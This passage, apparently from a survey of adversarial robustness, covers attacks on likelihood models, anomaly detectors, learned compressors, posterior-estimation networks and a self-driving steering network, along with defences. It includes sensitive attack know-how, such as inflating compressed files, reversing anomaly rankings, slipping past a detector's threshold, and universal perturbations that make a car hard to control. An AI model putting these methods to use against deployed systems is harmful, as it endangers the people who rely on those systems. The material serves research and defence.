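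For GLOW they compared adversarial training, on perturbed images only, with what they call hybrid adversarial training, in which half of each batch is clean. Both used ten attack steps and a budget of 8. These are the average scores in bits per dimension:

| Training | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, budget 4 | Bedrooms, no attack | Bedrooms, budget 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.4 | 320 | 2.4 | 15.2 |
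| Adversarial | 4.7 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Hybrid | 3.6 | 5.3 | 2.9 | 5.0 |

Hybrid training gave about the same protection as adversarial training and worsened the likelihood of clean data much less. Pope and colleagues call the loss marginal, but 0.5 bits per dimension on photographs of bedrooms is large by the field's standards. *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* (2024) reports the same difference between GLOW and a flow-matching model from 2023, on another set of photographs.

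A model that perfectly learned an equal mixture of clean and perturbed images would give each clean image at least half its original density, a loss of at most one bit for the whole image. GLOW lost about 600 bits per CIFAR-10 image under hybrid training, so its loss comes from the limits of the network or its training rather than from the objective. The Gaussian, by contrast, can't avoid its loss because it has to cover both kinds of data with a single bell curve.

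Pope and colleagues also generated images with an adversarially trained GLOW model. The ordinary model assigned these images very low likelihoods, much as it does for attacked images. The adversarially trained model had evidently learned to reproduce the perturbations along with the photographs.

### When a lower score is correct

As in regression, part of the change in output may be correct. If the data come from the Gaussian in the two-axis example and the model has learned it exactly, the attack still lowers the log-likelihood by 0.5 at the mean, and the new score is correct.

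Random noise should raise the number of bits per value that a density model assigns, and we can calculate a minimum for the noisy score. Uniform noise between −8 and 8 covers 16 brightness levels, so describing it takes $\log_2 16=4$ bits per value. Ignoring the clipping at black and white, no density model can therefore average fewer than 4 bits on photographs with this noise. RealNVP scores 4.8 on noisy bedrooms, which is close to this limit. It scores 2.7 on clean ones, and a model that kept that score after the noise was added would be wrong.

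There is no such calculation for adversarial perturbations. A camera would almost never produce those exact patterns, so a very low density might be right. A detector that flags a perturbed photograph is even useful in one sense, because someone did tamper with the image. But it still fails if a hospital needs to know whether the patient's scan is unusual.

The hybrid model's clean score is nearly as good as the ordinary model's, but its score under an attack with the same budget is only 5.3. A model can therefore fit the CIFAR-10 photographs well without scoring 320 under attack. The test set contains no perturbed images, so we can't use it to tell which model is closer to the true density away from the data.

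The model's score is harder to defend in the reverse attack. CIFAR-10 consists of pictures of animals and vehicles, and nothing suggests that the true density is nearly as high for certain patterns of static as for these pictures. The score is almost certainly wrong, and a detector that relied on it would miss an obvious anomaly.

Even a correct density may be a poor measure of how unusual an input is. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that densities depend on the coordinates used to describe the data. For example, replacing each measurement from a bell curve with its percentile gives every possible value the same density. No perturbation can then change the log-likelihood, even though the replacement loses no information. How much an attack can change the log-likelihood therefore depends partly on the choice of coordinates.

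*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) proves that likelihood is the best possible detector if the anomalies are uniformly distributed. This assumption fails under attack, because the attacker picks the rare anomalies to which the model assigns a high likelihood.

### High scores without an attack

Density models also assign high likelihoods to unrelated, unperturbed images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained several kinds of model on CIFAR-10 and found that they assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers from the SVHN data set than to CIFAR-10's own test images. The same happened with other pairs of data sets, and even with flows whose Jacobian determinant was constant.

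*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that likelihood falls as images get more complex. The Gaussian attack suggests that this is because a smooth image has little of the fine pattern that lies along the narrow axes, so it sits close to the mean along the axes where the density falls fastest. The reverse attack has to move a noisy image toward the mean along these same axes. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review, also attributes the high scores of smooth images to low-variance directions that dominate the likelihood.

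An input with high density can also be atypical. In a standard Gaussian with $d$ dimensions, the density is highest at the mean, but nearly all samples lie at a distance of about $\sqrt d$ from it, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) therefore proposes rejecting inputs with unusually high or unusually low likelihood. This can catch images of house numbers that receive too high a likelihood. It gives less protection against the reverse attack, because an attacker can stop raising a noise image's likelihood once it reaches an ordinary value.

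Newer models also assign higher densities to simpler images. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) found this pattern in flows, diffusion models and models that predict one pixel after another. It persisted even when the training set was a single image to which an earlier model had assigned a very low density. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) found the same pattern in rectified flows.

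A diffusion model's likelihood comes from a differential equation that turns an image into noise without random steps, which makes the model a continuous normalising flow. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) steered generation towards high densities and obtained blank images, cartoons and blurry pictures, although the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring a picture raised its likelihood. On a set of face photographs, the likelihood had a 97% correlation with the amount of information in the image. Their method has no perturbation budget, so it is not an adversarial attack, but it shows how far a model's likelihoods can rise above those of real photographs.

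The problem is less general than these results may suggest. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) found it milder in some more flexible flows. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) examines why it is rare in tabular data, which lacks the smooth regions and fine textures of photographs.

*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) corrects the ranking by adding more noise to inputs that differ from stored examples of normal data. The correction works even if the flow receives only noise in place of the image, so most of the useful information must come from the comparison with the stored examples, which a white-box attacker would presumably target.

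### Attacks on compressors, anomaly scores and autoencoders

No published work appears to repeat the experiments by Pope and colleagues on newer flows, so the reported figures describe models well behind the current ones. The Gaussian analysis doesn't depend on the age of the model, and later attacks on related systems have exposed similar weaknesses.

In image compression, an attacker who lowers the likelihood makes the compressed file larger. A learned compressor converts an image into a shorter list of rounded numbers and estimates their probabilities. The length of the file is close to the negative base-2 logarithm of those probabilities. *MALICE* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) aimed to fill up a device's storage or network connection this way, using repeated gradient-sign steps with a budget of 7/255. Across 36 models, the average bits per pixel grew by a factor of 1.6 to 56.

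Attacks never increased the compressed size by more than a factor of 2.5 for the simplest design, which uses a fixed distribution for each number. The more vulnerable designs predict a separate bell curve for each number from other parts of the compressed image. They are probably fragile because a badly predicted number takes many bits to encode when the predicted curve is narrow. At ten standard deviations from the centre, the squared term alone adds 72 bits.

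The 56-fold increase in file size is better evidence of a fault than a low score from GLOW. Although some growth would be reasonable because a perturbed image contains more detail, this increase occurred at the lowest quality setting, where a compressor ought to discard faint detail. Current compressors remain fragile in other ways. In *NIC-RobustBench*, Bychkov, Abud and colleagues (2025) attacked ten families of compressor and found that those built on generative models suffered some of the worst damage to the decompressed image. They attribute this to those compressors' representation of the whole image, but note that these compressors are also larger. They found no publicly available compressor with adversarial training.

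Anomaly detectors that use scores other than likelihood are open to the same two-way attack. *PatchGuard* (Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues, 2025) raised the anomaly scores of normal images and lowered those of anomalies, with a budget of 8/255. It measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random anomaly gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal image, so 50% is chance. On a set of industrial images, the AUROC of seven standard detectors fell from at least 98% to less than 14%, so the attack nearly reversed their rankings. The paper's own detector, trained on perturbed normal images and artificial anomalies, fell from 88% to 71%.

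*Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025) reports a detector that kept an AUROC of 100% under PGD attacks meant to make anomalies look normal. However, the data were synthetic, and the detector already separated anomalies from normal data perfectly without an attack.

Variational autoencoders are density models that encode an image as a distribution over a short code and reconstruct the image from a sample of that code. They can compute only a lower bound on the likelihood, and most attacks on them aim to change the code or spoil the reconstruction rather than change the likelihood. Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, found that some of these models had looked robust only because the attacks were weak. The attacks were weak because layers that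 almost erase certain directions also shrink the gradient reaching the input.

The attack multiplies the change in the output by the sum of the changes in the hidden layers. If the gradient of the output fades, the search can still use gradients from earlier layers. On NVAE, a large variational autoencoder with many layers that cause this fading, a universal perturbation from the attack distorted the output 38% to 57% more than earlier attacks did. On a smaller model with few such layers, it did about as well as they did. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) applies adversarial training to the encoder, using PGD to find the perturbations. If PGD's gradients fade in the same way, both the training and any test that relies on PGD would use perturbations that are too weak.

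## Attacks on estimated posterior distributions

A density estimator can also take an observation as input and output a distribution over the unknown quantities that produced it. For example, an epidemiologist may have a record of infections and want to know how fast the disease spreads and how fast people recover. A simulator computes an infection curve from any pair of these rates, and the estimator works in reverse, inferring the rates from the curve. By slightly altering the curve, an attacker can make the estimator output the wrong rates with high confidence.

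### Amortised inference

Bayes' theorem gives the plausible rates as a posterior distribution:

$$p(\theta\mid x)\propto p(x\mid\theta)\,p(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the unknown parameters and $x$ for the observation. The prior $p(\theta)$ describes which parameters are plausible before seeing the data. The likelihood $p(x\mid\theta)$ is the probability density of the observation for given parameters. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is the standard way to draw samples from a posterior. It moves through the parameter space in random steps and accepts or rejects each one, so that it visits every region in proportion to its posterior probability. MCMC has to evaluate the likelihood at every step and requires a new run for each new observation. Many simulators only produce random data and can't compute a likelihood.

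Amortised Bayesian inference does most of the computation in advance. In its most direct form, neural posterior estimation, researchers draw parameters from the prior, run the simulator and store the resulting pair $(\theta_i,x_i)$. After many repetitions, they train a conditional density estimator $q_w(\theta\mid x)$, often a normalising flow, to minimise

$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\log q_w(\theta_i\mid x_i).$$

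*Simulation-Based Empirical Bayes* (2026) describes training a network to estimate the posterior as supervised learning on simulated pairs. With a flexible enough network and enough simulations, the minimum of the training loss gives the exact posterior for every observation the simulator can produce. Inference for a new observation then takes one pass through the network. *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?* (2025) reserves the word "amortised" for methods that need no further training or approximation for each observation. Networks that learn the likelihood instead don't qualify, because they still need MCMC afterwards.

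Training does not constrain the network's output for observations that the simulator would never produce. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) warns that the method's validity therefore depends on how well the simulator fits reality. An attacker can look for inputs outside the simulator's range, or for inputs within it where the network has learned the posterior badly.

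### Maximising the KL divergence

Gloeckler, Deistler and Macke (2023), in *Adversarial robustness of amortized Bayesian inference*, look for the perturbation that moves the estimated posterior furthest:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_w(\theta\mid x)\,\|\,q_w(\theta\mid x+\delta)\big).$$

There is no formula for the KL divergence between two flow outputs, so Gloeckler and colleagues estimate it from five parameter samples at each of 200 PGD steps and from 256 samples when measuring the final result. They obtain the gradient by reparametrisation, as in the attacks on sampled forecasts. This is not strictly necessary for the divergence above, because the samples come from the clean posterior. That posterior does not depend on $\delta$, so the attacker can differentiate $\log q_w(\theta\mid x+\delta)$ directly. Reparametrisation matters for the reverse divergence,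 where the samples come from the perturbed posterior. Gloeckler and colleagues also tried attacking with it and found no clear advantage for either direction.

The attack also clips each perturbed observation to the range of values in the test data, which excludes some impossible inputs.

### The weakest direction

For small perturbations, a second-order approximation shows where the network is most sensitive. Let $s(\theta)=\nabla_x\log q_w(\theta\mid x)$ be the gradient of the log-density with respect to the observation, and $H(\theta)$ the matrix of second derivatives. Then

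$$\log q_w(\theta\mid x+\delta)\approx\log q_w(\theta\mid x)+s(\theta)^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H(\theta)\,\delta .$$

The KL divergence is the average drop in log-density over parameters drawn from the clean posterior. In that average the linear term vanishes, because a density integrates to one for every $x$:

$$\mathbb{E}[s(\theta)]=\int\nabla_x q_w(\theta\mid x)\,d\theta=\nabla_x 1=0 .$$

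The second derivative of a logarithm is $H=\nabla_x^2q_w/q_w-ss^\top$. The first part of $H$ averages to zero for the same reason, which leaves $\mathbb{E}[H]=-\mathbb{E}[ss^\top]$. The result is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^\top\mathcal I_x\,\delta,\qquad \mathcal I_x=\mathbb{E}\big[s(\theta)\,s(\theta)^\top\big].$$

$\mathcal I_x$ is the Fisher information matrix with respect to the input. With an $L_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$, the best perturbation points along its top eigenvector, and the divergence is half the largest eigenvalue times $\varepsilon^2$. This is the same kind of problem as finding the top singular vector of a regression model's Jacobian. If the posterior is a Gaussian with fixed covariance $\Sigma$ and a mean with Jacobian $J$, then $\mathcal I_x=J^\top\Sigma^{-1}J$, so the matrix measures how far the mean moves relative to the posterior's width.

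The exact divergence has zero gradient at the clean input, but the five-sample estimate has a random gradient there. This random gradient has covariance $\mathcal I_x/5$, so it already tends to point in the sensitive directions.

Suppose a network outputs a Gaussian with mean $2x$ and variance 0.01. The Fisher information is $2^2/0.01=400$, and a perturbation of 0.1 produces a divergence of

$$\tfrac12\times400\times0.1^2=2\ \text{nats}$$

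The KL divergence is 2 nats (a nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural). The approximation is exact here because the mean is linear and the variance is constant. The mean has moved by 0.2, or two standard deviations. With a variance of 0.0001, the same movement would be 20 standard deviations and the divergence would be 200 nats, so a confident posterior is easier to attack by this measure.

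A divergence of 2 nats is not necessarily an error. Suppose $\theta$ has a standard normal prior and an instrument measures $0.495\,\theta$ with noise of standard deviation 0.05. In that case, the exact posterior is nearly the Gaussian in the example. The perturbation of 0.1 is twice the standard deviation of the noise, and a perfect network's outputs before and after it should differ by about 2 nats.

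### Experiments on six simulators

Gloeckler and colleagues trained a flow on 100,000 simulations for each of six tasks, then attacked 10,000 held-out observations per task. They varied the budget $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 2, in units of the average standard deviation of the simulated data. The table gives the actual $L_2$ length of the perturbation at $\varepsilon=1$ and, for comparison, the typical length of the simulator's measurement noise, calculated from the noise's standard deviation.

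| Task | Parameters | Numbers in the observation | Perturbation at $\varepsilon=1$ | Typical noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Gaussian | 10 | 10 | 1.05 | 0.32 |
| Predator and prey populations (Lotka–Volterra) | 4 | 100 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Handwritten digits from an autoencoder's decoder | 3 | 784 | 0.25 | 1.40 |
| Voltage of a nerve cell (Hodgkin–Huxley) | 7 | 200 | 18.26 | 1.41 |
| Epidemic (SIR) | 2 | 50 | 0.30 | varies with infections |
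| Epidemic on a grid (spatial SIR) | 2 | 900 | 0.22 | varies |

For every task and budget, the attack moved the posterior further than random noise of the same length. On every task except the linear Gaussian one, the average divergence was several orders of magnitude larger.

This difference between tasks is partly due to the number of inputs. In the second-order approximation, random noise produces a divergence of $\varepsilon^2/2$ times the average eigenvalue of $\mathcal I_x$, while the attack produces $\varepsilon^2/2$ times the largest. With $n$ inputs, the largest eigenvalue is at most $n$ times the average. The attack's advantage is therefore at most tenfold on the linear Gaussian task if the network is accurate. On the SIR task, the approximation allows at most a fiftyfold advantage, so a gap of several orders of magnitude means the approximation is inaccurate at these budgets.

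They also measured coverage, which is how often a posterior's 90% region contains the true parameters. For a well-calibrated posterior, this is 90% of cases. Under stronger attacks, the regions missed the true parameters far too often because the estimated posteriors were narrow and in the wrong place. Random noise reduced coverage much less. An attack that directly lowered the density at the true parameters also greatly reduced coverage, but it requires knowing those parameters, which are unknown for real data.

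Perturbing the data also changes the exact posterior, so the size of the divergence alone doesn't show how badly a network has failed. For a linear simulator with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the exact posterior's divergence is at most $\|\delta\|_2^2/(2\sigma^2)$. On the linear Gaussian task, this is 55 nats at $\varepsilon=1$. Attacks on most networks trained on 100,000 simulations produced divergences close to the exact posterior's maximum, so those networks were about as sensitive as they should be. Networks trained on 1,000 simulations were much more fragile.

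For the nerve cell, the same formula gives a rough guide of about 17,000 nats at $\varepsilon=1$ and about 170 at the smallest budget. These perturbations are larger than the measurement noise, so an exact posterior might also move a long way. The predator–prey and digit tasks are cleaner tests because their perturbations are smaller than the noise.

Density estimators based on simple Gaussians, mixtures of Gaussians and two kinds of flow were similarly robust when trained on enough simulations, so the extra flexibility of flows is not the main cause of their vulnerability to attacks.

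#### A neural circuit in a crab

The largest test used a model of a circuit in the crab *Cancer borealis*, in its stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of nerve cells that controls stomach movements. The model has three neurons with eight membrane conductances each, plus seven synapses, for a total of 31 parameters. Gloeckler and colleagues ran 8 million simulations and kept the 750,000 with biologically plausible output. Each observation was three voltage traces of 800 values each.

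Without an attack, simulations from the estimated posterior closely matched the observed voltages. After a small perturbation, they no longer matched, and the posterior was overconfident. This network received the raw voltage traces, whereas earlier studies of this circuit had reduced the traces to summary statistics chosen by experts. Experts can design such statistics to ignore certain disturbances, so the result may not apply to those studies.

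### Why the posterior moved

A large change in the estimated posterior has three possible explanations. The exact posterior may have changed too, in which case the network's estimate may be correct. The perturbed data may no longer fit the simulator, so that the network receives an input unlike its training data. Or the network may have learned the posterior badly near an observation that the simulator could plausibly produce.

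Gloeckler and colleagues first examined predictive samples, generated by running the simulator on parameters drawn from the estimated posterior. If the network's posterior for a perturbed observation is correct, these simulations should resemble that observation, but they didn't. In an example from the nerve cell, the original and perturbed voltages each had a single spike, while simulations from the attacked posterior had two. Simulations from the clean posterior would have matched the perturbed data much better, since the two observations were nearly identical.

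This is strong evidence that the response is incorrect, but it doesn't show whether the perturbed data still fit the simulator. On the SIR task, infections in one attacked curve had nearly reached zero and then rose again at the end. The simulator can't produce such a rise, and its noise can't explain it either, because the noise is proportional to the number of infections. A barely visible change in the curve can therefore greatly change the likelihood and the exact posterior.

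A comparison with MCMC tests the network more directly. The SIR, predator–prey and digit simulators have computable likelihoods, so Gloeckler and colleagues could estimate the posterior for the perturbed data without the network. They ran 100 chains in parallel, fitted a flow to the results and used it to produce the final samples. MCMC was unnecessary for the linear Gaussian simulator because its posterior has an exact formula.

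In the published digit example, the exact posterior barely moved while the network's output changed drastically. The predator–prey example was similar, so in both cases the error came from the network. On the SIR task, the exact posterior also moved substantially, but the network's output did not match it and often looked arbitrary. A poor fit to the simulator and a faulty network both seem to have contributed to this result.

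They also compared the network's posterior with the exact one on 100 random pairs of clean and perturbed observations, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions that can be estimated from samples. The network's posterior was fairly close to the exact one on clean data and much further away on perturbed data. They report no such comparison for the nerve cell, the spatial epidemic or the crab circuit, so the size of the network's own error in those cases is uncertain.

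Finally, they checked whether different networks failed on the same observations. On the SIR task, the parameters behind the most successful attacks differed between density estimators, although similar estimators shared some weak spots. If the simulator alone caused these weak spots, they should largely coincide across estimators. Scarce data can't explain all of them either, because some lay where training examples were plentiful. This test compares which observations are vulnerable, not the perturbations, so it provides only indirect evidence on whether attacks transfer between networks.

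### Penalising the Fisher information

Since the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix determines the worst small perturbation, an obvious defence is to penalise that eigenvalue during training. Computing it for every observation takes too long. Gloeckler and colleagues penalise the trace instead, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues and therefore at least as large as the biggest one:

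$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q_w(\theta\mid x)+\beta\,\mathrm{tr}(\mathcal I_x)\big],\qquad \mathrm{tr}(\mathcal I_x)=\mathbb{E}\,\|s(\theta)\|_2^2 .$$

The trace is the average squared length of the log-density's gradient, so training doesn't require building the matrix. A few parameter samples give a noisy estimate, and a moving average of the penalty's gradient over training steps reduces the noise.

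For one kind of flow and 100,000 simulations, training took about 60 seconds without a defence and 250 seconds with the penalty. Adversarial training took 770 seconds. TRADES, a defence from image classification that penalises the divergence between clean and attacked outputs, took 2,790 seconds. All three defences made attacks much less effective, but averaging ten networks or adding random noise to the training data barely helped.

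The penalty also broadened the posteriors. Under attack, their credible regions usually still contained the true parameters but were wider than necessary. Some scientists prefer this error because an overconfident posterior can rule out the truth, though an overly wide one wastes information in the data.

The example with mean $2x$ and variance 0.01 shows how this happens. If the data come from that example's simulator and $\beta=0.001$, the network that minimises the penalised loss has a slope of 1.98 and a variance of 0.018. A perturbation of 0.1 then produces a divergence of 1.1 nats instead of 2. The mean moves almost as far as before, so nearly all the improvement comes from the wider distribution. On clean data, the average divergence from the exact posterior is only 0.07 nats. But the original response to the perturbation was correct in this example, and the penalty reduces it by making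 the network less accurate.

Gloeckler and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their experiments. For a range of values of $\beta$, robustness improved greatly while the log-likelihood on clean data hardly changed. A very large $\beta$ makes the network ignore the observation and output the prior, which no attack can change. They note that the penalty changes the estimate even with infinite data, but in their derivation for a simple Gaussian model, the extra variance disappears as the data set grows. This happens because the derivation sums the training loss over all examples but averages the penalty, so the penalty's relative weight shrinks.

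The comparison with MCMC is better evidence for the defence than the smaller divergence, because it shows how the posterior should change under attack. On the SIR examples, the posteriors from penalised networks moved in the same direction as the exact ones but were wider. The defence also reduced the error on attacked digits and predator–prey data, but made errors on clean data somewhat larger.

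### Checking the answer by importance sampling

Where the likelihood is available, a scientist can check the network's answer for each observation. Dax, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, do this for DINGO, a network that infers the masses, spins and position of merging black holes from detector data. They draw samples $\theta_i$ from the network's posterior and give each one the weight

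$$w_i=\frac{p(x\mid\theta_i)\,p(\theta_i)}{q_w(\theta_i\mid x)} .$$

If the network is exact, all the weights are equal. A parameter to which the network assigns too little density gets a large weight, and one with too much gets a small weight. The weighted samples follow the exact posterior, as long as the network's output covers all of it. The sample efficiency,

$$\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{n\sum_i w_i^2},$$

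is the share of the $n$ samples that effectively remain. It is 100% for equal weights and $1/n$ if a single sample has all the weight.

In the Gaussian example, if an attack shifts the network's posterior by two standard deviations while the exact posterior stays fixed, the efficiency drops to $e^{-4}$, or 1.8%. If the exact posterior shifts by the same amount, the efficiency stays at 100%. The check therefore distinguishes a faulty network from one that responds correctly to the data, but it can't undo the harm from false data.

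Dax and colleagues first tried to shift or truncate DINGO's posterior with very small changes to the data, but could barely change it. They attribute this to the very noisy training data, which smooth the network, and to the network's first layer, which starts from the main patterns in clean gravitational-wave signals and so filters out much of a perturbation that doesn't look like such a signal. They report neither a perturbation budget nor figures for these attacks, so DINGO's robustness is hard to compare with that of the networks Gloeckler and colleagues attacked.

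They then removed the limit on the perturbation. Starting from random noise, they took 400 gradient steps towards data for which the network would output the same posterior as for GW150914, the first gravitational wave detected. The resulting data looked clearly different from the real signal, but the two posteriors were almost identical. Importance sampling revealed the failure, with an efficiency of 0.006% compared with 1.48% for the real signal. At those efficiencies, 100,000 samples would give an effective sample size of 6 instead of 1,480.

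This attack used a simpler version of DINGO because the attacker could not compute the gradient of the usual version, which refines its answer iteratively. The usual version reached an efficiency of 28.8% on the same real signal. Across 42 black hole mergers, the median efficiency was 10.9% with one model of the waves and 4.4% with another, so an efficiency of 1.8%, as in the Gaussian example, would not stand out much. Some real events with instrument glitches or unusual signals scored below 1%, so a low value is a reason to investigate but does not prove an attack.

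The check can also miss an attack that removes part of the posterior. Suppose the exact posterior has two equal peaks and an attack makes the network output only one of them. All the samples then have equal weights and the efficiency is 100%, although half of the posterior is missing. The training loss heavily penalises a network that misses part of the posterior, but only on data like the training data. A white-box attacker could aim for this failure, and the failed attempts to truncate DINGO's posterior are the only published evidence here on how hard it would be.

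Importance sampling also slows amortised inference. Each weight needs a simulated waveform, and with 64 processor cores the whole analysis took up to an hour per event with the faster waveform model and about ten hours with the slower one. Without importance sampling, DINGO usually takes under a minute. This form of the check also can't be used with simulators that can't supply a likelihood.

### Adjusting the summary at test time

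Many networks for posterior estimation receive a short summary of a data set, such as its mean, instead of every observation. A few bad observations can then distort the whole input. If 20 of 100 measurements are too high by 8, the mean of all 100 is too high by 1.6. In *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation*, Khoo, Prangle and colleagues (2026) correct the summary before passing it to the network and leave the network unchanged.

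They first train a second network, the decoder, on the existing simulations. For any summary $s$, it predicts how individual observations would be distributed. When real data arrive, an optimiser searches for the summary whose predicted distribution $P_s$ best matches the observed one $\hat P$:

$$s^*=\arg\min_s\ \mathrm{MMD}^2\big(P_s,\hat P\big).$$

The posterior network then receives $s^*$ in place of the original summary. The choice of distance matters because an outlier can make the KL divergence arbitrarily large, whereas its influence on the MMD is limited. In practice, the decoder only predicts the averages of a fixed set of wave-like functions of the data, which are enough to approximate the MMD. The search then needs neither a likelihood nor further simulations.

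Khoo and colleagues proved that, under regularity conditions, a very small fraction of outliers changes the posterior only by a proportionally small amount, wherever the outliers lie. In their experiments, up to half of the 100 observations in each data set were contaminated. The method improved on ordinary posterior estimation for Gaussian data, random time series and an epidemic with delayed weekend reports, although a method with an explicit model of the errors did better on the epidemic. It also helped with electron microscope images of a protein, where noise images replaced some of the real ones.

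None of these tests used gradient-based attacks. The proof assumes that most observations are genuine and a few are arbitrarily wrong, whereas an adversarial perturbation can change every observation slightly. The method also needs a summary and a set of repeated observations, so it doesn't apply to a network that reads a single raw voltage trace. Bharti, Dellaporta and colleagues (2026), in *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference*, prove robustness to outliers for another amortised method, but they aim to handle faulty instruments and human error rather than adversarial attacks.

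A white-box attacker could exploit the rule for adjusting the summary. Khoo and colleagues adjust it only if the data and the decoder's prediction differ by more than a threshold, which they set using clean simulations. In the Gaussian experiment, moderate outliers often stayed below the threshold and distorted the posterior, while larger ones triggered the adjustment and did less damage. An attacker who knows the decoder could compute the threshold test's gradient and use it to keep the perturbed data just below the threshold.

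## Whether a perturbation carries over to other inputs and models

Most of the attacks described so far compute a perturbation for one input and one model, then test it on the same ones. An attacker can't always do this. Someone who tampers with a car's camera may be unable to read each frame first, and would then need a universal perturbation, which is the same for every frame. Someone who can't read the target model's weights may attack a substitute model instead. Success depends mainly on how closely the gradients align, across inputs in the first case and between the two models in the second.

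### The gradient-alignment rule

Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients of two models' outputs at the same input. With an $L_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$, the best perturbation against model A is $\delta=\varepsilon g_A/\|g_A\|_2$. If model B is close to linear within the budget, the same perturbation moves its output by

$$g_B^\top\delta=\varepsilon\,\|g_B\|_2\cos\varphi ,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. An attack computed on B itself would move the output by $\varepsilon\|g_B\|_2$, so the cosine is the share of the white-box effect that carries over. With a cosine of 0.2, a fifth of it does. The formula also covers a single model at two inputs, with $g_A$ as the gradient at one input and $g_B$ as the gradient at the other.

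For example, the models $3x_1+4x_2$ and $4x_1+3x_2$ have gradients with a cosine of 0.96, so a perturbation for one works almost as well on the other. The perturbation for the first model has no effect on the model $4x_1-3x_2$. Unrelated gradients in $n$ dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt n$, positive or negative. For a steering image of 49,152 numbers, this is about 0.0045, so the transferred perturbation does no better than random noise. A cosine of 0.2 is about 44 times as large.

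An attacker may also stop as soon as A's output has moved by a chosen amount $t$. The perturbation then has length $t/\|g_A\|_2$ and moves B's output by

$$t\,\frac{\|g_B\|_2}{\|g_A\|_2}\cos\varphi .$$

Transfer in this case is asymmetric. A model with a small gradient requires a larger perturbation, which has a stronger effect on a model with a large gradient.

Research on classifiers supports both parts of the rule. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) identifies the size of the target's gradient and the cosine between the target's and substitute's gradients as two main factors in transfer. The third is how much the substitute's loss would vary with a different training set. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) found that perturbed images with larger gradients on the target classifier tended to transfer better, whichever method produced them.

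The rule is only a local approximation. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) reports that the gradients of a substitute classifier and its target can grow more different as an iterative attack proceeds. Later steps may therefore strengthen the attack on the substitute but have little added effect on the target.

### Why equally accurate models can have different gradients

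Two models can make the same predictions on ordinary data and still have very different gradients, because the data barely constrain the gradients in directions in which the data hardly vary. For example, if the two gradients share a component of length 1 in directions that the data do constrain, and each also has an unrelated component of length 2 in other directions, the cosine of the angle between them is $1/(1+4)=0.2$.

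The best perturbation against A moves A's output by $2.24\varepsilon$ and B's by only $0.45\varepsilon$. If the attacker used only the shared component, each output would move by $\varepsilon$. The strongest white-box perturbation is therefore not the best one for transfer.

An attacker can approximate the shared component by averaging the gradients of several substitute models, because the unrelated parts partly cancel. In this example, the cosine with a new model's gradient rises from 0.2 with one substitute to 0.38 with ten, and approaches 0.45 as more are added. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes an attack on classifiers that uses several models at once for the same purpose.

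Similar perturbations can fool models trained on different examples if the models learn similar weights. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows this with two logistic regressions trained on different subsets of handwritten 3s and 7s.

### One perturbation for a whole drive

Averaging also produces universal perturbations. If $N$ inputs have gradients of equal length and each pair has cosine $c$, the best universal $L_2$ perturbation points along their average. It achieves this share of the shift from perturbations fitted to each input:

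$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(N-1)c}{N}} .$$

With many inputs, the share approaches $\sqrt c$, so a cosine of only 0.05 gives 22%. The test inputs should be new because, for 25 inputs with completely unrelated gradients, the share is 20% on those inputs but about zero on any others.

In *Adversarial Driving*, Wu, Yunas and colleagues (2021) compared universal and image-specific perturbations on a steering network designed by NVIDIA. They trained the network on about 8,000 images from a driving simulator. The network's output ranges from −1 (left) to 1 (right).

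The image-specific attack takes one signed gradient step per frame to raise or lower the steering output, so it doesn't require the correct angle. The universal attack goes through a recorded drive. Whenever the network steers opposite to the direction the attacker wants, the attack changes the frame along the gradient until the output changes sign. It then adds a small fraction of that change to the universal perturbation and clips the result to the budget.

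The table gives the average absolute change in steering over 800 attacks, with budgets that appear to be in brightness levels out of 255:

| Budget | Random noise | Universal | Image-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.037 | 0.145 |
| 1 | 0.0020 | 0.111 | 0.478 |
| 2 | 0.0048 | 0.129 | 0.733 |
| 4 | 0.0150 | 0.113 | 1.490 |
| 8 | 0.0278 | 0.128 | 2.447 |

With a budget of 1, the universal perturbation had 23% of the effect of the image-specific attack and 55 times the effect of noise. It made the car hard to control in sharp bends, while the image-specific attack drove it off the road within seconds. The image-specific attack ran at 20 to 30 frames per second on a laptop processor, so its main drawback is that the attacker must read every frame.

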